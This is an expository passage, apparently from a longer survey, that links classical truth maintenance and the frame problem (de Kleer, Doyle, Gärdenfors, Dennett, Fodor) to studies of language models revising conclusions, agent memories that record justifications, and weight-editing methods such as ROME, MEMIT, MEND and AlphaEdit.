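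His solution is to label each node with the sets of assumptions from which it follows, which he calls environments. The label leaves out inconsistent environments and any that contain another environment in the label. The system keeps a separate list of the inconsistent environments, or "nogoods". To check whether a node holds under a given set of assumptions, the system looks for an environment in the node's label whose assumptions are all in that set.

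For the three candidates, let P be the assumption that B has priority, T that B has the top score, and N that nobody has priority. (N must be a separate assumption because de Kleer's basic version has no out-lists.) P supports choosing B, and so do T and N together, while P and N contradict each other. The label for "choose B" is therefore {{P}, {T, N}}. Before the withdrawal, the assumptions are P and T, which include the first environment. Afterwards, they are T and N, which match the second. The label doesn't change, and it lists the second reason for choosing B before anyone withdraws the first.

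The drawback is that n assumptions have up to 2ⁿ combinations. De Kleer recommends his version for tasks that require many or all of the possible solutions, and notes that limiting the search to a few takes extra work.

### Ten language models on the same task

Park and colleagues gave the task to ten open-weight models with 4 to 32 billion parameters, all much weaker than the best models available when the study appeared in November 2026. Each model answered the question, then received the withdrawal and the same question again, with the whole conversation, including its first answer, still in the prompt. The correct answer stayed the same in half the trials and changed in the other half because the researchers had swapped two scores.

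The models' first answers were correct essentially every time. After the withdrawal, the models' accuracy averaged 93.1% when the answer should change but only 46.7% when it should stay the same. When the researchers asked for a short written explanation before the answer, the averages were 91.8% and 74.5%.

The high score on the changing cases may partly result from the same mistake. A model that treated the withdrawal as disqualifying B, then chose the better of the other two, would get every changing case right and every preserving case wrong. Park and colleagues found written explanations in which the model left out the candidate who had lost priority and compared only the remaining two. Scores on the preserving cases varied widely between models. Qwen3-14B scored 17.1%, below the smaller Qwen3-4B at 29.2%, while Llama-3.1-8B scored 91.1%. Llama also got 96.8% of the changing cases right,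 so a model of this size can do the task.

The researchers adapted three existing datasets in the same way. In bAbI, the model has to work out where someone is from reports of people moving between rooms. In FOLIO and ProofWriter, it has to classify a statement as true, false or unknown given some premises. In one ProofWriter-style example, the premises are that Anne is blue and kind, that blue people are quiet and that kind people are quiet. If someone withdraws "Anne is blue", it still follows that Anne is quiet. If they also withdraw "Anne is kind", the answer becomes "unknown".

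| Task | First answer | Should stay | Should change | Should stay, with reasoning | Should change, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Priority | 100.0% | 46.7% | 93.1% | 74.5% | 91.8% |
| FOLIO | 63.1% | 30.9% | 81.3% | 53.5% | 80.9% |
| ProofWriter | 52.7% | 28.6% | 42.3% | 41.2% | 58.4% |
| bAbI | 76.1% | 64.5% | 56.4% | 79.8% | 80.1% |

On FOLIO and ProofWriter, the models also tended to give up sound conclusions, but these results are harder to interpret. The models often got the first answer wrong, and the scores include those trials. Whenever the answer should change, the correct new answer is "unknown", so a model that tended to answer "unknown" after any withdrawal would score well on half the test.

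bAbI is the exception. Without written reasoning, the models did worse when the answer should change than when it should stay. A likely explanation is that dropping the old answer gains nothing here. If someone withdraws the latest report of Mary's movements, the model has to go back to the report before it and name that room.

The tasks also differ in whether the withdrawal removes a reason at all. In the priority task, it always does. In bAbI's preserving cases, the researchers withdrew an outdated report or one about somebody else, neither of which supported the answer. Their FOLIO example withdraws "Anna is a teacher" and asks whether Milo the cat is an animal. Some ProofWriter questions have only one set of supporting facts, which the preserving withdrawal leaves intact. Because the first reason is still there in these cases, a wrong answer cannot come from overlooking a second one.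 It looks more like a general tendency to abandon an answer after a withdrawal.

### Instructions and training

Park and colleagues then gave five of the models instructions, such as to work from the remaining evidence and keep the previous answer if it still had support. Instructions of this type raised accuracy on the preserving cases by an average of 3.2 percentage points, compared with 1.4 for general advice to be careful and accurate. On the priority task, they raised accuracy by 8.6 points, but general advice raised it by 7.0. On FOLIO, accuracy fell slightly.

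Fine-tuning helped much more. The researchers trained the five models with LoRA on 500 examples from each dataset, or 1,000 for the priority task. Accuracy on the preserving cases of the same dataset rose by 44.5 points for the priority task, 36.1 for FOLIO, 53.2 for ProofWriter and 31.5 for bAbI. Accuracy on the changing cases also rose on average, so the models had not simply learned to repeat their earlier answers. After training, all five models scored above 98% on both kinds of case in the priority task.

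Little of this carried over to other tasks. After training only on the priority task, the models gained 6.0 points on FOLIO's preserving cases, 2.0 on ProofWriter's and 5.8 on bAbI's, though Llama lost 10.8 on FOLIO. A model that had learned to look for remaining reasons should have gained more. Park and colleagues leave open whether the training taught a general ability to reassess evidence or only patterns specific to each dataset.

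They also tried to find out which part of the conversation the models relied on, by blocking attention from the last token of the prompt to either the evidence or the first answer. On the priority task, blocking the evidence lowered accuracy on the preserving cases by 12.3 points, while blocking the first answer made almost no difference. The other datasets showed no consistent pattern. Hidden states elsewhere in the prompt may already contain information from the blocked text, so the experiment cannot show whether a model recomputed its answer.

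### Evidence in the prompt and facts in the weights

All of the evidence in these tests is in the prompt. The candidates and scores are invented, so a model has learned nothing about them in training, and it can still read the surviving evidence after the withdrawal. The tests therefore bear on in-context editing, but they don't show what happens when a weight edit removes the support for a fact that a model learned in training. Even the fine-tuning changed how the models handle a type of question, without inserting or removing any particular fact.

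These models dropped a conclusion that they should have kept, whereas edited models usually fail by keeping one that they should have dropped, as when a model still places Messi in the French league. In Doyle's terms (though nobody in the editing literature puts it this way), a league that a model learned directly from text resembles a premise, which has an empty in-list.

### Whether to store reasons at all

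Doyle's system follows the foundations theory of belief, in which a belief is rational only if the believer has a satisfactory reason for it. In the rival coherence theory, a belief needs only to fit with the believer's other beliefs, and its origin doesn't matter. The philosophers Gilbert Harman, in a 1986 book, and Peter Gärdenfors, in a 1990 essay, argued for the coherence theory and against systems like Doyle's, and Doyle answered them in 1992. Gärdenfors also helped develop AGM, the standard formal theory of belief revision.

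One objection to truth maintenance was that people do not reason this way. Experiments show that people rarely remember why they believe something, and often go on believing it after the original evidence has been discredited. Doyle replied that a useful program need not imitate people, and that people might prefer one that reasons better than they do.

Harman also held that one may go on believing something until there is a specific reason to stop, a principle that the foundations theory seems to reject. Doyle accommodates it by giving each belief a single justification that has an empty in-list and "someone has directly challenged this belief" on its out-list. Every belief then persists by default, through the same device as the justification for inertia above. A system that records reasons can therefore be as conservative as its designer wants.

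Gärdenfors's main objection was that people seldom withdraw the justification for a belief, so keeping track of all justifications takes far more effort than it saves. Doyle pointed out that Gärdenfors had not calculated how much computation either approach requires. Relabelling takes time at worst proportional to the cube of the number of beliefs involved if no justification has an out-list, but it can take exponential time if some do. Using Gärdenfors's preferred alternative, a ranking of beliefs by how reluctantly one would give them up, also takes exponential time in the worst case, even if the ranking never changes. Almeida and Casals (2026), in *From Doyle to AGM*, write that exact AGM revision is still infeasible for large applications, and that the theory gives little guidance on where the ranking should come from.

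Gärdenfors also argued that a good enough ranking of beliefs makes recorded reasons unnecessary, because the ranking already captures how one belief depends on another. Suppose we believe that it is raining and that Oscar is wearing his hat, and then give up the belief about rain. Whether we should keep the belief about the hat depends on whether we hold "it is raining or Oscar is not wearing his hat" more firmly than "it is raining or Oscar is wearing his hat". If we do, Oscar wears the hat only because of the rain, and we drop both beliefs. If we hold the second more firmly, he wears it anyway, and we keep the belief about the hat.

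Doyle's answer concerns beliefs with more than one reason. The best available definition, which Gärdenfors took from the philosopher Wolfgang Spohn, counts one belief as a reason for another if giving up the first means giving up the second as well. This fails when the second belief has other support. If it has two independent reasons, we can give up either one and keep the belief, so by this definition neither is a reason. B's priority would not count as a reason either, because losing it changes nothing, even though it was the reason for choosing B. Doyle did not prove that a better definition is impossible, and he concluded that the two theories have more in common than their defenders thought. Gärdenfors also took reasons into account. *The dynamics of belief systems* (Gärdenfors, 1992) gives the case of a faulty measuring instrument, where we discover that our reasons for some beliefs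 are invalid and so must give those beliefs up.

The dispute suggests several alternatives to stored justifications for language models. If the evidence is in the prompt, a program could delete the withdrawn sentence and ask the model again, without needing a record of the old reasons. This would not work for facts in the weights, because nobody has a list of the remaining evidence. A model could instead derive a player's league on demand, as in the database of footballers. Or, following Gärdenfors, it could hold the dependence implicitly, in what it would predict if a fact were different. A model that reliably answered "Which league would Messi play in if he left Paris for Miami?" would contain the information needed to revise his league, though the edit would still have to use it.

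### Agent memories that record reasons

Some researchers have returned to explicit justifications, which they store outside the model. AI agents that work over many sessions often keep notes in an external memory. Several papers from 2026 cite Doyle and describe systems that add links between these notes. *Memories That Outlive Their Reasons* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that publishes software. In one simulated history, the agent verifies a library, a model that the library uses and the key that signs the model. Twenty-two sessions later, the user mentions that someone has revoked the key. Six sessions after that, the user asks the agent to publish the library. The memory still contains the note that the library passed verification, which was true at the time, and neither the note nor the request mentions the key.

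Their system, Tether, attaches to each such note a list of the exact versions the result depends on. Before the agent reads a note, a program follows these links through the whole memory. If anything further up the chain has failed, the program shows the result as unsettled, and the agent checks again. With an ordinary memory of separate facts, the agent published 62% of the objects that had a failure somewhere up the chain. With Tether, it published 0.3%, and made 37% fewer checks than an agent that verified everything. When the model that writes the notes and the agent that reads them were both shown the entire memory of separate facts, the agent still published 25% of these objects.

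The experiment also bears on Gärdenfors's argument about effort. Discarding every earlier result after any failure was as safe as Tether for objects further down the chain but took 32% more checks, so the links saved work. Before any failure, however, the ordinary memory was completely safe and needed few checks. The simulated histories contain failures by design, and the links would save less work where reasons rarely fail.

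Tether depends heavily on complete links. In the main experiment, the user stated each dependency in the same message that asked for the verification. When the user stated it in a separate session, the agent published 9.4% of the affected objects if that session came before the verification request and 22.1% if it came after. Almost all of these errors came from missing links. The agent published 40 of the 81 affected objects whose chain had a gap, but only 1 of the 370 whose chain was complete. When a weaker model wrote the notes, it missed both links and failures, and the share of affected objects published rose to 30%.

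Other systems leave more of this to a model's judgement. In *TRACE* (2026), one step proposes pairs of notes that might conflict and another examines each pair. For instance, a later conversation about trains should not cancel an itinerary, but a change of destination should cancel a recommendation for the old one. The method is not guaranteed to find every dependency. Wang and colleagues, in their work on an agent's notes about its user, likewise warn that wrong judgements about dependence can cause missed or unnecessary revisions.

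None of the results for Tether involve a belief with two independent reasons. In Tether, an object passes only if everything it depends on passes, so a single failure puts the result in doubt. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PACMI*, describe their system as truth maintenance for an agent's memory, and a single failure has the same effect there. The system marks each note as active, in need of verification, of historical interest only, or superseded. If a user moves from Sydney to San Francisco, the old address becomes superseded but remains available for questions about the past, and the program downgrades the notes that depended on it. A note with several supports receives the most severe downgrade that any of them calls for. Under Doyle's rule, by contrast, one surviving justification keeps a node IN.

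The evidence that PACMI's propagation improves answers is weak. Its test has 100 short cases with 300 questions, and the researchers supplied the links by hand. Turning off propagation raised the number of wrong answers from 3 to 11, a difference that was not statistically significant.

*The Value of Memory in Language Agents* (2026) comes closer to Doyle's rule. It recommends storing the source and reason for each claim, and holding back an update until the program has validated everything the update depends on. This prevents some damage but can also block correct updates. Rechecking the stored support can release updates whose justifications still hold, though this benefit has to be weighed against the work of searching and checking.

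## Dennett's robot and the bomb: which consequences are worth checking

With Thielscher's influence relation or Doyle's justifications, a program only has to check the facts that recorded links connect to a change. Without such links, it has to work out which of its beliefs the change might affect, and that takes time. The philosopher Daniel Dennett illustrated this difficulty in *Cognitive Wheels* (1984) with a story about three robots.

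### Three robots

The first robot, R1, learns that its spare battery is in a locked room with a time bomb. The battery is on a wagon, so R1 pulls the wagon out of the room. The bomb is also on the wagon, so it comes out as well. R1 knew where the bomb was, but had no procedure for deriving the side effects of moving the wagon. Dennett traces this fault to the assumption behind STRIPS that an action changes only what its description lists. Under that assumption, carrying a plate of turkey to the table would leave the turkey in the kitchen. R1's failure is an instance of the ramification problem, and it resembles the failure of an edited language model that gives Messi's new club but still gives his old league.

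The second robot, R1D1, deduces the implications of a plan before acting on it. It proves that removing the wagon will not change the colour of the walls, and the bomb goes off while it is working on a proof about how often the wheels will turn. Given enough time, R1D1 could derive that the bomb will move with the wagon, but it has no way to reach that conclusion before the trivial ones. More knowledge would not help. Dennett imagines that R1D1 also has the exact probability of every effect, such as 0.997 that the bomb stays on the wagon and 0.999996 that the room contains no live elephants. R1D1 would still have to find the first figure among all the others. Because a robot could have all the right beliefs and still not find the one it needs in time, Dennett denies that the frame problem is just the problem of induction, which concerns what we should believe on the evidence we have.

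The third robot, R2D1, labels each implication as relevant or irrelevant so that it can ignore the irrelevant ones. It sits outside the room, adding thousands of implications to its ignore list, until the bomb explodes. R2D1 cannot ignore an implication without first considering it. Dennett quotes the AI researcher Marvin Minsky, who argues that adding axioms about relevance would not solve this. Because classical logic is monotonic, a program with such axioms would still derive all the unwanted theorems, and then a statement that each is irrelevant.

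Dennett concludes that a robot needs to leave most of its knowledge unused at any moment, and to select what it does use without an exhaustive search.

### The technical problem and the philosophers' problem

The technical frame problem is about writing rules compactly, so R1D1 might still run out of time even if Reiter's axioms solved it completely. Dennett admits that he uses the name for a larger problem, which the AI researcher Patrick Hayes called "the whole pudding".

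Chow (2013), in *What's the Problem with the Frame Problem?*, distinguishes limiting how much a system considers from getting it to consider the right things. A system that consulted only the top three items on a grocery list would do very little computation, but the items would rarely help. R1D1 fails because working through implications takes it too long. A robot that stopped after three implications would avoid that failure but probably still miss the bomb.

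### Any belief may bear on any other

The philosopher Jerry Fodor argued that nobody can specify in advance which things are relevant, because any belief may turn out to bear on any other. In Chow's example, the seemingly unrelated result of a football match bears on whether there is beer in a friend's fridge if the friend's team was playing and the friend drinks heavily after a win. Gryz (2013), in *The Frame Problem in Artificial Intelligence and Philosophy*, varies Dennett's story to make the same point. If the battery were on the floor, the robot could ignore the fact that the bomb is on the wagon. If it were −100°C outside the room, the cold would disable the bomb, so the plan's safety would depend on a temperature that the robot had no reason to check.

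A program given a list of what is relevant in each context would first have to recognise which context it was in. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus objected that recognising a context requires picking out its relevant features, and that these depend on a wider context, which the program would also have to recognise, and so on without end.

Fodor called the resulting difficulty "Hamlet's problem", the problem of when to stop thinking. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains it with a robot that takes a cup from a cupboard. The robot must update the location of the cup and of any spoon in it. It can safely assume that everything else is unchanged only once it has found all the consequences, and it cannot know when it has. Fodor concluded from this that the mind's general reasoning could not be computation of any kind we understand, because in his view computation works on the local form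 of each symbol, while relevance depends on a whole body of beliefs.

Fodor also attacked the assumption that most things stay the same when something happens. He defined a particle as a "fridgeon" at a given time if and only if his fridge is on at that time. Switching the fridge off then changes a property of every particle in the universe. Logic can express this change in one short formula, so fridgeons are no obstacle to the technical solutions. But they show that the common-sense law of inertia works only if we apply it to suitable properties, and Fodor saw no principle for choosing them.

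Gryz answers that this point can be made without strange properties. The location of an elementary particle is an ordinary property, and it changes even more often than whether the particle is a fridgeon. We ignore the location because it makes no difference to anything we do. On this view, the fridgeon argument adds little to the problem of relevance.

### Sleeping dogs and limited minds

Most symbolic programs limit the computation needed for updates by using what the AI researcher Drew McDermott in 1987 called the "sleeping dog" strategy. The program changes only the parts of its database that represent something it has evidence has changed, and does not examine the rest. A robot making tea would update its records of the cup and the cupboard and not look for a spoon. However, the strategy does not specify how the program should recognise the parts that need changing. Fodor called it empty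 without an account of what counts as a fact for the purpose at hand.

McDermott and others also pointed out that people often miss consequences. Novice chess players, for example, overlook moves they could have worked out. A theory of bounded rationality, which judges reasoning by what limited time and memory allow, would therefore accept a robot that uses rules of thumb and is sometimes wrong. Richard Samuels compared such rules to a search engine, which finds pages among billions without reading them all. Fodor replied that deciding where a rule of thumb should stop looking still requires a judgement of relevance. A search engine can find every page that mentions both bananas and mandolins, but the results don't show why anyone would need to consider the two together.

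Fodor added that a mind with several rules of thumb would need another rule to choose between them, and so on. Chow finds this argument weak, because a few features of a situation could trigger a rule without deliberation. But he accepts the point about relevance. Programs with such rules succeed because programmers have already worked out which information matters for which task. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) likewise notes that rules of thumb tend to be specific to one type of problem, such as chess.

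Several critics think Fodor set the standard too high. Steven Pinker objects in *So how does the mind work* that Fodor credits ordinary common sense with what the scientific community achieved over millennia. *Frame Problems, Fodor's Challenge, and Practical Reason* argues that Fodor relies on a norm of rationality that nobody could satisfy. Chow agrees that people neither solve the problem in its strongest form nor try to, and thinks they get by because their knowledge is well organised. He compares this to looking for a Sherlock Holmes novel in a large bookcase, which is quick if the books are ordered by author, whereas no search method works well if they are in random order.

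This reply is persuasive about people, but it moves the difficulty to how knowledge is organised, and Chow only sketches how a mind might organise it. Shanahan's judgement that the technical problem is "more-or-less solved" leaves this question open. Seager, in *Frame Problems, Emotions and Axiological Projectivism*, also considers the technical problem solved but finds it puzzling how people detect what is relevant, and he explores the idea that emotions direct their attention to what matters. Gryz doubts that even the technical problem is solved. In 2013 he asked why, if it was, researchers had not built the thinking machines it had prevented them from building. His objection has less force now that language models can do many open-ended tasks, though their abilities do not come from a logical solution to the frame problem.

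### Do neural networks escape?

All three robots store separate sentences and derive others from them. A neural network does neither, so some philosophers hoped it would avoid the problem. Horgan and Tienson suggested that a solution could come from treating a network as a dynamical system, one whose state changes over time according to a mathematical law. Dreyfus was drawn to similar work that treats the brain as a system whose past experience shapes the states it tends to settle into. Such a system would respond to what matters without searching a list of facts.

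Haselager and Van Rappard (1998), in *Connectionism, systematicity, and the frame problem*, argued that the problem is just as serious for networks. A network spreads each piece of information over many units, and they doubted that this method could handle complexly structured information at a realistic scale. Samuels argued the same in 2010 while defending the classical theory that thinking is computation over symbols. If networks face the problem too, it is no reason to give up the classical theory.

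Language models hold very large numbers of facts, which answers part of the doubt about scale. They also select information differently from the robots. *Toward a Theoretical Understanding of Transformer Attention* (2026) describes attention as soft selection, in which the weight of each token depends on its relationship to the one being processed. Irrelevant tokens receive small weights, so the model needs no separate step to list what to ignore. It computes a weight for every token it can attend to, but in a fixed number of steps, so it cannot get stuck as R2D1 did. A model that writes out its reasoning before answering can still deliberate too long, which is a version of Hamlet's problem. Attention limits the computation needed for selection, but the weights can still be wrong, so it doesn't guarantee that the model selects the right information.

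Few studies since 2024 have tested language models on this question directly. Oka (2025), in *Evaluating Large Language Models on the Frame and Symbol Grounding Problems*, asked 13 models to act as a city guide. The prompt listed ten facts, including an old café, a building about to collapse, train delays and mimosa in bloom, and each model had to say which affected the route to the library. It then added that the path near the café was closed and that the user wanted to take a train to a museum afterwards. These additions made the café and the train delays relevant, although a guide could have ignored both before.

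GPT-4o graded five answers from each model, scoring each answer out of 60. OpenAI's o3 averaged 53.6, GPT-4o itself 47.0, Gemini 2.0 Flash 44.6 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet 41.0. The small open models did much worse, averaging between 0 and 28. Newer models have overtaken all of these, so the scores are a poor guide to current ability. The test is also much easier than the robots' task, because the prompt contains all the candidate facts and R1D1 could have handled ten implications.

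*Foundations of Artificial Intelligence Frameworks* (2025) takes the opposite view, that neither symbolic nor statistical AI can overcome the frame problem. It compares the problem to how trained systems fail on cases outside the range of their training, but gives little argument that the two are the same.

### What an editor has to decide

Someone who edits a language model also has to say which other facts the change affects, but is better placed than the robots. The editor usually has no deadline like the bomb and can spend days on the question before releasing the model. The domain is often fixed as well. If a test of editing uses triples with 100 relations, its designer can check one by one whether a change of club could affect each relation. The designer can then solve Hamlet's problem of when to stop thinking by stopping at the end of the list. Critics of classical AI likewise noted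 that its successes came in domains such as chess, where the potentially relevant facts were known in advance.

A fixed list spares the editor an endless search, but the editor still has to judge which relations are relevant enough to include. Suppose the list included "lives in the same country as Messi". If Messi moved from France to the United States, this relation would change for all of the roughly 400 million residents of the two countries. By Cohen and colleagues' measure of severity, an ordinary transfer would then be an extremely severe edit. Nobody would include such a relation, for the same reason that nobody counts fridgeons, but the definition of a ripple effect does not exclude it, so the designer of the list has to.

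A fixed list also covers only the questions in the test, but people can ask a released model anything. An edited model could answer every question on the list correctly yet be wrong about whether a fan in Paris can still see Messi play at home on a Saturday.

The sleeping-dog strategy is harder to apply to a language model than to a database, although editing researchers do not discuss it under that name. Leaving a sentence alone in a database takes no effort, but a weight edit can alter other facts that share the changed weights, so the editor has to work to preserve them. In-context editing avoids this problem, but the model then has to use the sentence in the prompt for questions it bears on and ignore it for the rest.

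## The Eiffel Tower in Rome: writing one fact into a model's weights

Much later work on weight editing builds on Rank-One Model Editing (ROME). Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) introduced it in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* to test an idea about where models store facts, not as a practical tool for making many edits. In an example on the project's web page, they changed a small part of GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome. Given a prompt about travelling to the tower from Berlin, the edited model answered as if the tower were in Rome. It also suggested places in Rome as nearby sights.

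### Choosing a layer by causal tracing

Meng and colleagues used causal tracing to choose which layer to edit. This method runs a model three times on a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown". In the first run, the model predicts "Seattle", and they record every hidden state. In the second, they add random noise to the numbers that represent "Space Needle", so the model will probably get the answer wrong. The third run repeats the second, except that they set one hidden state back to its value from the first run. If "Seattle" becomes more likely again, that hidden state carries information the model uses to recall the city.

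The researchers did this for 1,000 facts that GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters and 48 layers, already got right. The noise cut the average probability of the correct answer from 27.0% to 8.5%. Restoring a single hidden state at layer 15, at the last token of the subject's name, raised it by 8.7 percentage points on average. They then restored the outputs of feed-forward and attention blocks separately, ten layers at a time. At the subject's last token, the feed-forward blocks recovered up to 6.6 points and the attention blocks 1.6.

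Meng and colleagues concluded that feed-forward blocks in the middle layers recall facts about a subject when the model processes the end of the subject's name, and that attention later copies the result to the end of the prompt. In GPT-2 XL, ROME edits layer 18, near the centre of the range of layers where feed-forward blocks most affect recall.

### One key and its new value

ROME applies the key-value picture of feed-forward blocks to this layer. A key k is the list of numbers that enters the block's second matrix, W, and its value Wk is the list that leaves it. For the Eiffel Tower, the key k* is what the model computes at the last token of "Eiffel Tower", averaged over short random texts placed before the name. A model processes text from left to right, so the key cannot contain a relation that comes after the name. It represents only the subject, whereas in EvoEdit's account the key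 also encodes the relation. Different questions about the tower therefore retrieve much the same value from this layer.

To find the new value v*, a program replaces the block's output with a vector and adjusts that vector by gradient descent, leaving the weights unchanged, until the model gives "Rome" a high probability after a prompt about the tower's city. A second term in the calculation keeps the model's predictions after "Eiffel Tower is a" close to the original ones, so that the model still treats the tower as a tower. This safeguard sometimes fails. After an edit that credited the video game Sonic Drift 2 to Microsoft, GPT-2 XL described the game as a standard for Microsoft Office.

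The last step changes W so that k* retrieves v*. Meng and colleagues assume that training has already made W the best least-squares fit to the existing pairs of keys and values. They look for a matrix W′ that fits those pairs as well as possible while satisfying W′k* = v* exactly. The solution is:

W′ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k*)ᵀ, where Λ = (v* − Wk*) / ((C⁻¹k*)ᵀk*)

Wk* is the old value, so v* − Wk* is the change the edit must make. C is KKᵀ, where the columns of K are the existing keys, and it measures how strongly those keys point in each direction. Nobody has a list of a model's keys, so the researchers estimate C from 100,000 keys that the model computes while processing Wikipedia articles. C⁻¹ is the inverse of C, and ᵀ turns a column of numbers into a row. The denominator is a number that scales the update so that multiplying the edited matrix by k* gives exactly v*. Multiplying the column Λ by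 a row gives a matrix of rank one, which gives the method its name.

A two-dimensional example shows how the update affects other keys. Let W and C both be the identity matrix, which returns every vector unchanged, and let k* = (1, 0) and v* = (0, 1). The old value is (1, 0), so the required change is (−1, 1). The denominator is 1, so Λ is also (−1, 1). Multiplying Λ by the row (1, 0) and adding the result to W gives W′, whose rows are (0, 0) and (1, 1). The key (1, 0) now retrieves (0, 1), as intended, and the key (0, 1) still retrieves (0, 1). But the key (0.8, 0.6), which used to retrieve (0.8, 0.6), now retrieves (0, 1.4).

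The value for any key k moves by a fraction of the required change, equal to (C⁻¹k*)ᵀk divided by (C⁻¹k*)ᵀk*. This fraction is 1 for k*, 0 for (0, 1) and 0.8 for (0.8, 0.6). It measures how much k overlaps with k*, after C⁻¹ has reduced the weight of directions that are common among the sampled keys. The formula does not depend on whether one fact follows from another. If (0.8, 0.6) were the key for the Louvre, the edit would also shift the Louvre's value by 80% of the change used to move the Eiffel Tower to Rome.

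*SUIT* (Park, Kim and Jo, 2025) traces some overlap to features that the key for "Chrome" shares with many other subjects, such as being a proper noun. The method estimates the shared part from 10,000 subjects and subtracts it from the key before editing.

For single edits, the overlap causes only modest damage. Meng and colleagues tested ROME on CounterFact, their set of 21,919 records, each specifying a false fact to write into the model. In GPT-2 XL, ROME made the false object more likely than the true one in 100.0% of cases, and in 96.4% when the researchers rephrased the prompt. They also tested similar subjects that should not change, such as the Louvre when an edit moves the Eiffel Tower. For these, the true object was more likely in 75.4% of cases, compared with 78.1% before editing and 40.4% after ordinary fine-tuning of one layer.

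### Whether tracing finds the right layer

Causal tracing estimates which layers store a fact, but its results barely help predict how well an edit at a given layer will work. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) found this in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, using 652 facts that GPT-J got right. Tracing placed many of these facts outside layers 4 to 9, the range usually edited, yet edits in that range still worked. When the researchers edited each fact at nine different layers, the choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in edit success, and adding the tracing result raised this only to 94.8%. At layer 6, ROME's default for GPT-J, edits worked slightly less well on facts with a strong tracing effect there.

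Hase and colleagues found similar results when they erased or strengthened facts instead of replacing them, and when they used other editing methods. Tracing never explained more than an additional 3.2% of the variation. They suggest that many layers could store a given fact, so an edit in one layer can override what the others contribute. They still think tracing shows which hidden states carry a fact, though not which layer to edit, and they credit it with revealing the importance of the subject's last token.

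Researchers still use it for that purpose. *Circuit-Diff* (2026) repeats the tracing on a newer model, Gemma-2-2B, and selects layers 3 to 10. It also compares eight candidate layer ranges by making the same 1,000 edits in each, which is a more direct test.

The layer matters more for questions that use the edited fact indirectly. He, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions*, used two-hop questions, which require chaining two facts, such as "Which country is the tallest building in the world located in?" They used ROME to change the first fact in GPT-J. After edits at layer 5, the model correctly answered 92.5% of rephrased questions about the edited fact but only 28.3% of the two-hop questions. With edits at layer 20, those figures fell to 31.7% and 3.3%. When they changed the second fact instead, the model correctly answered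 10.0% of two-hop questions after edits at layer 20 and 3.9% after edits at layer 5. They attribute this to the model resolving the first fact in early layers and the second in later ones, so no single layer suits both.

Copying the edit into six layers raised average accuracy on two-hop questions from 16.1% to 31.6%, but the score for similar subjects that the edit should not affect fell from 76.3% to 17.0%.

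### Many edits at once, and learned edits

ROME works poorly for thousands of edits, so *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues, 2022) introduced MEMIT, which makes many edits together. The new keys form the columns of a matrix K₁, and the required changes in their values form the columns of R. The update to a layer is Δ = RK₁ᵀ(C₀ + K₁K₁ᵀ)⁻¹. C₀ is the counterpart of ROME's C, scaled by a number that sets how strongly to protect the old pairs.

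ROME requires k* to retrieve exactly v*, whereas MEMIT minimises the total error over old and new pairs. In the two-dimensional example, with C₀ as the identity, (1, 0) would retrieve (0.5, 0.5) under MEMIT, halfway between its old and new values. MEMIT also spreads the change over several layers (3 to 8 in GPT-J). The first of these six makes a sixth of the change, the next makes a fifth of what remains, and so on. After 10,000 MEMIT edits to GPT-J, the new object was more likely than the true one in 98.9% of cases, compared with 50.2% after 10,000 successive ROME edits.

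*Fast Model Editing at Scale* (2021) introduced MEND, which trains small networks to turn the ordinary fine-tuning gradient for a new fact into a more precise update. The gradient for a 10,000 by 10,000 matrix contains 100 million numbers, so these networks work on a much smaller set of vectors that determine the gradient.

*PropMEND* (2025) explains how the training works. For each practice fact, a program computes the gradient, transforms it and applies the result to the model. It then checks whether the edited model answers a paraphrase correctly and whether its output for a random unrelated question is unchanged. Training adjusts the small networks to do better on both checks. Neither check tests a consequence of the fact, so MEND isn't trained to get consequences right. MEND also becomes less effective as the number of edits grows. In Meng and colleagues' tests on GPT-J, it did well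 with one edit, much worse with six, and had almost no effect with 10,000.

### Protecting chosen keys

MEMIT allows some damage to old facts in order to store new ones. *AlphaEdit* (Fang, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) tries to prevent any damage to a chosen set of keys. The researchers collect these keys in a matrix K₀, using 100,000 triples from Wikipedia, and find the null space, the directions at right angles to every protected key. A projection matrix P removes the part of the update Δ that lies outside the null space, so ΔPK₀ = 0. Therefore (W + ΔP)K₀ = WK₀, which means each protected key retrieves exactly what it did before.

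In a real model, the protected keys have some component in almost every direction. Fang and colleagues therefore also allow edits in directions where these components are very small (eigenvalues of K₀K₀ᵀ below 0.01), so the protection is approximate. A separate term limits damage to earlier edits.

Suppose we want to protect (0.8, 0.6) in the two-dimensional example. The update can then use only the direction (0.6, −0.8). If we leave out the term that keeps AlphaEdit's updates small, the results are:

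| Key | Value before editing | Value after ROME | Value with (0.8, 0.6) protected |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |
| (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (1.33, −0.33) |
| (0.8, 0.6) | (0.8, 0.6) | (0, 1.4) | (0.8, 0.6) |

The protected key keeps its value, but the value for (0, 1), which ROME did not change, now changes a lot. If we also protected (0, 1), the edit would be impossible because no direction would remain for it. Real models have thousands of dimensions, which leave much more room for edits, but still a finite amount.

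Fang and colleagues made 2,000 edits to Llama 3 8B, in batches of 100. The new object was more likely than the true one in 98.9% of cases with AlphaEdit and 65.7% with MEMIT. For similar subjects whose facts should not have changed, the true object was more likely in 67.9% of cases with AlphaEdit and 51.6% with MEMIT, compared with 89.5% in the unedited model. AlphaEdit therefore still damaged many facts outside the protected set.

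### Damage from repeated edits

All of these methods harm models over long sequences of edits. *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) found that models edited repeatedly with ROME and MEMIT first gradually forget other facts and then suddenly collapse. AlphaEdit delays this damage. Suresh and Hariharan (2026), in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, reproduced its main scores at 2,000 edits and then continued to 10,000. By 5,000 edits, all four models they tested had fallen to 48% or 49% on the edited facts, no better than chance. GPT-J was back at 97.8% by 10,000 edits, which they could not explain. Llama 3 8B's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from about 0.6 to near 0.1 over the full sequence.

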